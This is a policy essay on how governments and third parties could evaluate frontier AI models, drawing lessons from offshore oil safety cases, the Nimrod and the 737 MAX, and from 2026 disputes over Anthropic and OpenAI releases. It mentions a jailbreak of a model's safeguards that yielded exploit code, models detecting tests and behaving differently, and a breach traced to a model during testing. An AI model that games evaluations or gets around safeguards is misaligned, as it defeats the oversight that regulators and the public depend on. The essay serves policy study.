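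Anthropic volunteered for the reviews, answered dozens of questions and published reports that exposed it to criticism. A company that needed approval before it could sell a model would have more to lose by answering honestly. METR would have struggled to detect careful lies. In 2025 it interviewed one employee, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for newer models. A regulator could demand documents and punish false statements, which would partly make up for a developer being less willing to cooperate.

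Anthropic also kept some control over what METR published:

| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, one interview | Check for confidential information; it changed nothing |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions | Redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point |
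| Automated research review, May 2026 | Private supplement and survey questions | Redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Internal version of the August report | Redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | 11 weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact; it removed most of the best evidence |

A veto makes the published reviews harder to interpret, because outsiders would not see a review that Anthropic had blocked. In spring 2026, Anthropic let METR say publicly that reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one never appeared. The harsh verdicts of May and October also suggest that Anthropic did not use the veto to suppress criticism.

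The redactions were a bigger problem in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it applies most strongly to the most useful evidence, because a leading developer will least want competitors to read what reveals most about how it works. The public then has to trust the reviewer's judgement, as METR acknowledged. A regulator with legal access to the full version, and staff who understood the data, could check the reviewer's work without making the redacted evidence public.

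*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. METR was not paid for its evaluation of Opus 5.5, but it reports that the companies it assesses have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. The charge that it is too small is harder to answer, because METR described its own October review of a central part of a 186-page report as lightweight.

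Anthropic has since widened METR's access, announcing on October 15, 2026, that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This addresses some of Gyges's complaints, though the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent.

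More access won't help much if nobody knows how to use it to reach a reliable verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the underlying evidence so that many researchers can debate it and standards can develop. Anthropic's redactions in November show how much commercial resistance that proposal faces.

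METR had no power to keep a model off the market in any of these cases. The public was already using Opus 4.6 when METR reviewed the sabotage report, and was still using it when METR found the evidence on automated research inadequate. METR expected that finding to lead mainly to a corrected sentence about the survey.

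## What do older industries show about leaving proof to the company?

The regulator that reviews safety cases in British offshore oil has had the power to stop an operation since the 1990s, a power METR lacks. An operator must write a safety case for each installation and may not run it until the regulator accepts the case. In aviation, reviewers passed badly wrong evidence from companies about the Nimrod patrol aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX, and people died.

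### Why Britain stopped relying on detailed rules for oil platforms

Britain first left offshore safety largely to the industry's own code. In 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank, killing 13 people, and the inquiry called for detailed legal rules. The rules came slowly, according to Paterson (2011), *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*. Parliament passed the main law in 1971 and left the details to regulations, which officials were supposed to be able to change quickly. The full set was not finished until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, when some of the North Sea's largest fields were already producing. So an agency that can write rules without waiting for a legislature may still fall years behind.

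On July 6, 1988, gas escaped and exploded on the Piper Alpha platform, and the explosion and fire killed 167 people. Workers had started equipment that was still under maintenance, because the permit system meant to prevent this had broken down between shifts. The explosion disabled the fire controls, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas that fed the fire.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, recommended replacing most of the detailed rules with safety cases. He thought these rules encouraged companies to follow the text instead of studying the hazards of their own platforms. They also dealt poorly with dangers that arise when several components interact, as happened on Piper Alpha. Cullen (1996) added in *The Development of Safety Legislation* that specific wording can become rigid and obsolete, and can weaken a company's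 sense of responsibility.

Of Cullen's reasons, the risk of obsolescence is the most relevant to the AI debate, but the others would apply even if drilling technology never changed. He also recognized that detailed rules tell companies what to do and make violations easier to detect. Britain therefore kept some of them, including a strict requirement for emergency shutdown valves.

Cullen was just as critical of the old regulator, the Department of Energy, whose inspections he called "superficial to the point of being of little use". Understaffing had made them worse, but he doubted that inspections of this type could ever have shown how well a company managed safety (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990).

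### Who accepts a case, and how many people it takes

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, took over offshore safety in 1991. Under the 1992 regulations, an operator had to show that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written when Barrell ran HSE's offshore division, explains why the regulator also had to accept each safety case. Onshore chemical plants only had to submit information, but offshore operators had to demonstrate safety, and Barrell thought it would be inconsistent to demand this without deciding whether they had succeeded.

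The company has the burden of proof. Once the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts its safety case, the company can face prosecution for not following the procedures it wrote.

Judging the cases took many more people than the old inspections. In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1990), an opposition spokesman said the Department of Energy had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. The energy secretary answered that the department now had 60 inspectors, and that hiring was hard even after a 23% pay rise. The latest figure below comes from an HSE job advertisement, *Offshore Inspection Management Team Inspector (Band 3 / SEO)*, which offers a salary of at least £73,335.

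| Date | People working on offshore safety | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1988 | 8 full-time field inspectors | Opposition spokesman, in Hansard |
| November 1990 | 60 inspectors | Energy secretary, in Hansard |
| April 1991 | About 100 staff in HSE's new division | Barrell |
| April 1992 | 226 staff, including 108 inspectors | Barrell |
| April 1994 (target) | About 400 staff | Barrell |
| Mid-2026 | About 140 engineers and scientists, who also cover pipelines, mines, diving and renewables | HSE |

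HSE allows itself 180 days to decide whether to accept the case for a platform that produces oil or gas, according to its *Framework Diagram* (2021). An assessment manager first reads the case and can return it within about two weeks if it is unlikely to be accepted. Specialists then assess the parts in their fields and send the company written questions. The assessment manager combines their findings into a recommendation, and a separate official makes the decision. HSE also has a procedure for when its specialists disagree.

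HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists guides for these specialists on 14 subjects, including well engineering, structural integrity and human factors. The specialists also use the 36 principles published in HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*. Under one of these principles, they check whether the company chose a suitable method for assessing risk and took account of the uncertainty in the results.

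HSE's reviewers have to understand the company's tests and calculations, even though they don't design them. A reviewer who could only check that each document contained a risk calculation would have passed two inadequate cases in the first round. In one, HSE's reviewers found fundamental flaws in how the owner of a drilling rig had calculated its risks, and the owner had to redo much of the work. In the other, the owner couldn't show that the risk to the rig's crew was tolerable, and it withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

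### Did safety cases make platforms safer?

The fullest early study is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). For 13 installations, the safety cases had enough figures to compare risk before and after the planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or about 70%, and most of the reduction came from three old platforms. These figures were calculated in the safety cases, and partly reflected work that companies had not yet finished. HSE also could not separate the effect of the regulations from everything else the industry did after Piper Alpha.

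The same study looked at how companies responded when HSE challenged their cases. By March 1995, HSE had sent companies 588 notes about issues that would or might prevent it from accepting their cases. In a sample of cases, only about 10% of HSE's notes led to tangible safety improvements, such as new equipment. About 45% led the company to explain its argument better, and the other 45% led it to supply more information.

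This looks like a poor return on a regime that had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE replied that companies which expected a thorough review fixed problems before submitting a case, and that this effect could be as large as the direct one. That is plausible, but a count of notes can't confirm it. HSE was also evaluating its own work, although it hired Aberdeen University to survey managers and workers. Of the 1,102 offshore workers who replied, 72% said the requirement made them more confident that companies were managing risks. Nearly a quarter thought safety cases were HSE's instructions to companies, which is the opposite of what Cullen intended.

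Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters were already rare. If the old system had continued to produce one every 25 years on average, roughly its record up to 1988, there would still have been about a one in four chance of none in the 33 years since the regulations took effect.

Inspections provide more frequent evidence, and it is less reassuring. Paterson describes an HSE programme covering about 100 installations, which reported in 2007 that pipes and valves were deteriorating and that companies struggled to track defective equipment. HSE had accepted these installations' safety cases. In 2018 the regulator warned the industry about stagnating safety performance, according to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). According to a training company's summary, Astutis' *Nearly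 One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (2025), inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed in 2024 as poor or unacceptable, though nobody died that year.

In December 2025, HSE warned about failures to isolate equipment from oil and gas before work on it, according to a question to a minister recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Offshore Industry* (2026). The Piper Alpha disaster began with a similar failure. A safety case that HSE has accepted can describe a good permit system that the crew ignores, so HSE also has to send inspectors to the platforms.

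The sociologist Charles Woolfson argued that the industry used the idea of modern, goal-setting rules to win more discretion over safety. Paterson still prefers safety cases, because he thinks no regulator could write detailed rules for such a complex industry. He also thinks the regulator's role is no smaller under safety cases, and that the regulator should concentrate on the risks that companies miss.

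### The Nimrod: a safety case that nobody read properly

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The physical cause was leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official review, which reported in 2009.

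Work on the aircraft's most recent safety case took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's findings as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, drew up the safety case with a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

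The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the review called the work "archaeological" because staff dug up old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

That assumption also explains much of the reviewers' failure. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the review found that it presented the work as finished without disclosing the scale of these gaps. The ministry's team had delegated the project to a relatively junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. Each organisation could feel reassured because the others were involved.

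Anyone could have caught the unfinished work by reading the reports and counting the unresolved hazards, without designing or understanding a test. Finding the fire risk took more skill, because an engineer had to look at the aircraft and recognise the danger of a hot pipe near a possible fuel leak.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes that the review found problems with a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases besides the Nimrod's. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases, written mainly by the people who operate the aircraft, and a regulator independent of those who pay for them. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

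### The Boeing 737 MAX: a test that left out the real failure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing has had a unit for this since 2009, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, it chose and paid the unit's members, who confirmed that designs met the FAA's rules. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

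The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. It initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing's unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

One new feature was MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply into the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and it could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not.

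False sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

Boeing had tested in simulators how pilots would react if the tail moved when it shouldn't. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that these tests had not included a faulty sensor, which would set off several other alarms at once. The test pilots had therefore faced an easier problem than the crews did. Boeing had also assumed that a pilot would respond within about four seconds. The House transportation committee's September 2020 final report describes a 2012 Boeing simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Members of Boeing's delegated unit knew of this result and did not tell the FAA.

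In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete system, so an official who read one of them carefully could still miss what the software could do.

The FAA's reviewers needed to understand the system well enough to notice that a test was missing and to demand one with a faulty sensor. The FAA didn't need to build a simulator or write the whole test programme, but what its reviewers had to do goes beyond interpreting a company's results and comes close to designing a test.

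Better analysis did not lead the FAA to a better decision after the first 737 MAX crash. The agency estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the plane only after the second crash.

The US grounding lasted 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once each time both show a steep angle, and can't overpower the pilot. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the members of units like Boeing's, and to check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating decisions on the most critical systems. Manufacturers must also disclose information about those systems.

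Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, partly because the alternative was expensive. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In February 2024 an expert panel reported that Boeing's reforms had reduced but not removed managers' opportunities to retaliate against members of the Boeing unit that does this work for the FAA. In September 2025 the FAA again let Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft.

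### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Reviewers in these industries had an easier task than reviewers of frontier AI because engineers already knew how the systems could fail. They knew, for example, that leaking fuel can ignite on a hot surface and that sensors break. A reviewer can work through a list of these failures and ask what happens after each one. Estimating the risks was harder, and HSE's 1995 study questioned the models and data behind some offshore calculations, such as those for ship collisions. But AI developers have no comparable models or data for estimating the chance that a model will pursue a goal it has hidden.

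Older industries also have long accident records, from which inspectors learn what to look for. The break-ins of 2026 began such a record for AI, but it doesn't cover the catastrophes that worry governments most. Even a 30-year clean record can be badly misleading, as the Nimrod's was, and METR had only a few weeks of clean record for Claude Opus 4.6.

HSE allows 180 days for one safety case, which is longer than ARC-AGI-3 remained a difficult test. An accepted offshore case can stay in use for years, with a thorough review every five years, or sooner if something important changes. A reviewer of AI models would have to work much faster or reuse most of the argument from one model to the next. The 737 MAX shows the risk of careless reuse. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key officials kept judging the earlier version.

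A valve also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, whereas an AI model may detect a test and behave differently. A well-known exception in engineering is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to monitor real use after release. But Volkswagen's engineers programmed the test detection deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. A model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find this just by reading its parameters.

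AI is in one respect easier to check than a platform. HSE can't set fire to a platform to test the operator's calculation, so it has to rely largely on reading and inspection. A regulator with access to a model can rerun the developer's evaluation, change the tools or the prompt, and repeat it a thousand times without hurting anyone, provided it contains the model properly. HSE's reviewers do without their own tests partly because the most important ones would be impossible, which is a poor reason for an AI regulator to do the same.

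## How much evaluation skill must a regulator keep?

A regulator that leaves the tests to others still has to tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones. An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on the regulator's skill. Developers submit 100 models, of which 90 are acceptable and 10 are too dangerous to release, but nobody knows which are which. The table gives the average results.

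| Reviewer | Good models approved | Bad models approved | Bad share of approved models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Skilled: passes 95% of good models and catches 80% of bad ones | 85.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Unskilled and lenient: passes 95% of both kinds | 85.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| Unskilled and strict: passes 50% of both kinds | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | none approved |

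The skilled reviewer approves 87.5 models and the lenient one 95. After the lenient review, the public faces the same share of bad models as if nobody had looked. The general rule is

odds that an approved model is bad = odds before review × (share of bad models passed ÷ share of good models passed)

If a reviewer passes the same share of both kinds, the fraction is one and the odds don't change, however strict the reviewer is.

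Moving the burden of proof to the developer changes what happens when the reviewer can't tell whether a model is dangerous. A regulator that can't evaluate any of the 100 models has to approve them all if it must prove danger, and refuse them all if developers must prove safety. Refusing them all stops the ten bad models but also blocks the 90 good ones. If each good model brings a benefit G and each bad one does damage D, refusing everything is better than approving everything only when D is more than 9G. With the skilled reviewer, releasing the approved models is worthwhile until D reaches about 43G.

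The burden of proof decides what happens when a developer's case is inconclusive, but telling a good case from a bad one depends entirely on the reviewer's skill. The burden can help indirectly by giving developers a reason to supply better evidence, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### Deciding without a standard: June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' frontier models before it had settled what a developer had to show. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models".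 Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

This was a plan for a regulator-designed test. The process was not due until August, but Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

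On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities when the company gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5,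 could write the exploit code.

If Anthropic is right, the Amazon result could not distinguish Fable from models that anyone could already use, so it was no evidence that Fable was more dangerous. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government may have had reasons it kept secret. But people with basic evaluation skills can quickly rerun a few prompts on older models.

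Some people in the government had those skills. American officials had helped attack Fable's safeguards before its launch. After the order, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, examined the original safeguards and an improved version. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, its evidence was a reason to question the order. The officials who made the decision either lacked that evidence, did not trust it, or gave more weight to something else.

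The government began to loosen its restrictions on Anthropic on June 26, when it let the company provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). That same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each with government approval. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*).

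Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers and received feedback. OpenAI described this cooperation as voluntary. In its tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. Officials had no published threshold of their own to compare with that judgement.

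The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and it stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. In return for the lifting of controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

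Fable came back on July 1 and GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman had a reason to be polite, but his remark is some evidence that the government's testers were competent. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much the tests, the new safeguards or the companies' promises influenced officials' decision to relent.

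A mistaken refusal is expensive even when officials reverse it quickly. Ball argues in *What Should Be Done* that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, so if that period lasts four months, Anthropic lost about a sixth of it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI disclosed in July. The breach came from OpenAI's own testing, not a customer's use, so it doesn't prove that officials were wrong to allow the release. But a review that focuses on misuse by customers can miss what a model may do on its own.

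### What state was CAISI in?

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that in May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. All five are voluntary. But the June order gave the decision about covered models to the NSA. Its section on frontier models did not name CAISI, and only required the agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency.

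According to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), the administration first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI. It appointed Chris Fall instead in April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Fall resigned in July and NIST's director took over as acting head.

On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) doesn't establish that the reports were true. If they were, the government was giving up one of the easiest ways to improve its evaluations, because outside researchers can find mistakes only in work they can read. A complete ban would withhold much more than dangerous details.

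Ball's June commentary on these events is worth checking against other sources because Ball has ties to OpenAI and Fathom. Most of it holds up, but one prediction failed.

| Ball's account in June | What other sources report |
|---|---|
| The voluntary program was really compulsory licensing | The order does not authorize licensing. The government used export controls against Fable and a request for GPT-5.6, though other critics also called the result licensing by the back door |
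| Nobody knew what a developer had to show | OpenAI said the framework did not exist yet, and Anthropic said governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak |
| Until there was a standard, the answer to every request for public release would be "no" | Both Fable and GPT-5.6 were public by July 9, before the classified process was due |
| Senior officials fired CAISI's new director within days | Mitchell reports that the administration first picked Burns and then appointed someone else |
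| CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the crisis | Ball relied on unnamed reports. By the end of June, CAISI researchers had tested Fable's safeguards |

There was no standard, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on four points: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if weaker models really could do the same. Scoring that point requires a capability evaluation, so an official who wants to dispute the score has to run a comparison or find someone who can.

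### The case for public testing

On June 10, two days before the order against Fable, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the FAA's for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) contrasts this proposal with OpenAI's plan, which gives the government's evaluator no power to stop a release. After the order ended, Anthropic still called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers and follows a durable, transparent process.

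A rule of this kind would have given Anthropic a test to pass and a way to contest the result. But the FAA is an imperfect model because it knew too little about a key part of the 737 MAX to judge Boeing's work. A regulator with the FAA's powers but without the staff to use them would resemble either the lenient or the strict reviewer in the invented example.

Governments also know things about threats that companies don't. An intelligence agency may know which vulnerabilities foreign hackers already exploit, and a weapons laboratory may know at which step most attempts to make a dangerous biological or chemical agent fail. An evaluator who knows that step can test whether a model helps with it. Without that knowledge, an evaluator may test a hundred easier steps and draw the wrong conclusion. OpenAI's own proposal similarly lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers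 among the things no private company can replicate.

The staff who test a model may not have access to this knowledge, even if others in government do. Khan says evaluators would need security clearances, and agencies would need ways to share secret data with a body in the Commerce Department. These arrangements don't yet exist in usable form, and setting them up may be harder than collecting the intelligence was. The June order avoids part of this problem by giving the NSA the main role, but its classified process covers only hacking, not biology or loss of control.

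The other argument for public testing is that it would be independent of the firms. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of people with new AI doctorates go into industry. Outside testers often depend on companies for access to models or free computing power. A public body with its own budget and a legal right of access would not have to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

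A public tester would still have to stay on good terms with its ministers. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and by June another part of the government was deciding whether the company's best model could stay on the market. Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute influenced the June order. But Roytburg and Nolan describe critics' fear that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets a government favour some companies. A public tester needs some protection from politicians as well as from companies, such as a fixed term for its director and a duty to publish its methods and results where that is safe.

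*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for guidance in nine auditing systems, from aircraft certification to company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the possible harm was severe and uncertain, the evidence was sensitive or hard to check, and a few firms dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation are examples. Private auditors did most of the auditing for radio devices and annual accounts, where there is much more to check and a mistake usually does less damage.

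Stein and colleagues divide AI audits by the access they need. In a black-box test, an evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also uses the model's internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in white-box and grey-box tests for critical risks. Private firms, under public oversight, could run simpler black-box tests and audit companies' management and security.

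The study did not measure whether the audits were effective, so the comparison of how these industries divide the work cannot show which division is best. Still, frontier AI has more in common with aviation than with radio devices. It has only a few leading developers, so a public body could plausibly examine all of them.

### What OpenAI's proposal leaves open

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on June 2. The law would be modeled on the main state safety laws and would override them. It would also require yearly audits by outside firms and make CAISI the government's main evaluator. Once CAISI had enough capacity, developers of the most capable models would need it to evaluate those models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and the developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

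Khan reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that most of what it needs to work still had to be built. "Severe risk" has no definition, although the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out these methods with the developers. Few of the certified firms that are supposed to do the assessments exist, so CAISI would have to help create them.

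In its blueprint, OpenAI calls its recommendations guiding principles and says policymakers should introduce new duties gradually. Gradual introduction is a reasonable way to build an institution. But Congress could override the state laws in a day, while developing assessment methods and training assessors could take years. In the meantime, developers might face neither the state laws nor assessments.

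The deadline is a further weakness, because the developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI lacks the staff or computers to finish evaluating it in time. Suppose CAISI has the skilled reviewers of the invented example but evaluates only half of the 100 models in time, and suppose, generously, that developers hold back every model it judges unacceptable. About 94 models then reach the public, and six of them are bad. That is 6.4%, compared with 2.3% if CAISI evaluated all 100, so the staff shortage undoes about half of what the skilled reviewers would achieve.

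Khan suggests a limited extension when the evaluator runs late. This seems better than automatic release or an open-ended delay, if the extension is short and the government can't keep renewing it. A developer should not lose months of sales because Congress underfunded CAISI.

Khan also questions why OpenAI relies on private assessors. The US government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many for officials to examine. There are only roughly five frontier developers, so officials could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Khan accepts that a mixed system may make sense if the number of models grows.

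### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff for auditing, if AI remains as risky and concentrated as they assume. They call this a rough first approximation. They scaled the staffing of other regulators to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and the industry is now much larger. The number of auditors need not grow in proportion, because the work depends more on the number of models and threats than on sales.

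Their study also gives a way to check the figure from below, since it assumes that gathering evidence on a single threat can take up to a dozen auditors. The work in a year is then

person-years = models × threats per model × auditors per threat × months per audit ÷ 12

Suppose that five developers each release four frontier models a year, and that each model needs three audits, for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. If each audit takes 12 people two months, the audits require 120 person-years of work a year. Designing new tests, running secure computers, dealing with companies' lawyers and managing staff would add to that, so a total of a few hundred person-years is plausible. The total would be lower if evaluators could reuse most of their work from one model to the next.

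Existing public bodies are smaller. In 2025 the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff, while the European AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, including lawyers, economists and administrators who work on the rest of the AI Act. Both figures have probably changed since. AISI has the stronger technical team for its size, but it depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. The AI Office has the power to demand access to a model, though only some of its staff could use that access.

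According to Khan, an early draft of the federal bill implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. If half went on evaluators and each cost $400,000 a year including support, that would pay for 125 evaluators, about enough for the 120 person-years above. Khan expects CAISI to be short of people rather than computing power, because evaluating a model takes little computing power compared with training it. Special hiring rules, like those the Commerce Department used for its semiconductor program, would let CAISI recruit faster but would not let it match the companies' pay.

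Many suitable recruits will come from the developers and may want to go back. CAISI would therefore need to keep staff out of decisions about former employers and require a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. Excluding everyone who has worked at a leading developer would avoid the conflict of interest, but it would also rule out many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

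### Four ways to divide the work

Each arrangement below leaves officials with a different part of the work. The first staff estimate comes from Stein and colleagues, and the others are rough guesses for a country with about five leading developers.

| Arrangement | What officials do | Staff | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government writes the tests | Design, run and interpret evaluations | Hundreds, mostly technical | Every covered model before release, with and without safeguards, and its internal workings |
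| Government repeats a sample of others' tests | Rerun and vary some evaluations, and interpret them all | 50 to 100, mostly technical | The same access, but only to the models it samples |
| Government licenses those who test | Judge the testers' methods and investigate failures | 30 to 60, about half technical | The testers' plans and full results, and a model when a result is in doubt |
| Government only reads reports | Check that reports are complete and consistent | 5 to 15 | None beyond documents |

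It makes most sense for a regulator to write its own tests where the government has secret knowledge, as with weapons and foreign hackers. A classified test also stays useful for longer, because developers can't easily train on it. For skills that companies understand as well as the government does, such as ordinary programming, a government team would spend much of its time replacing tests that someone else could have written.

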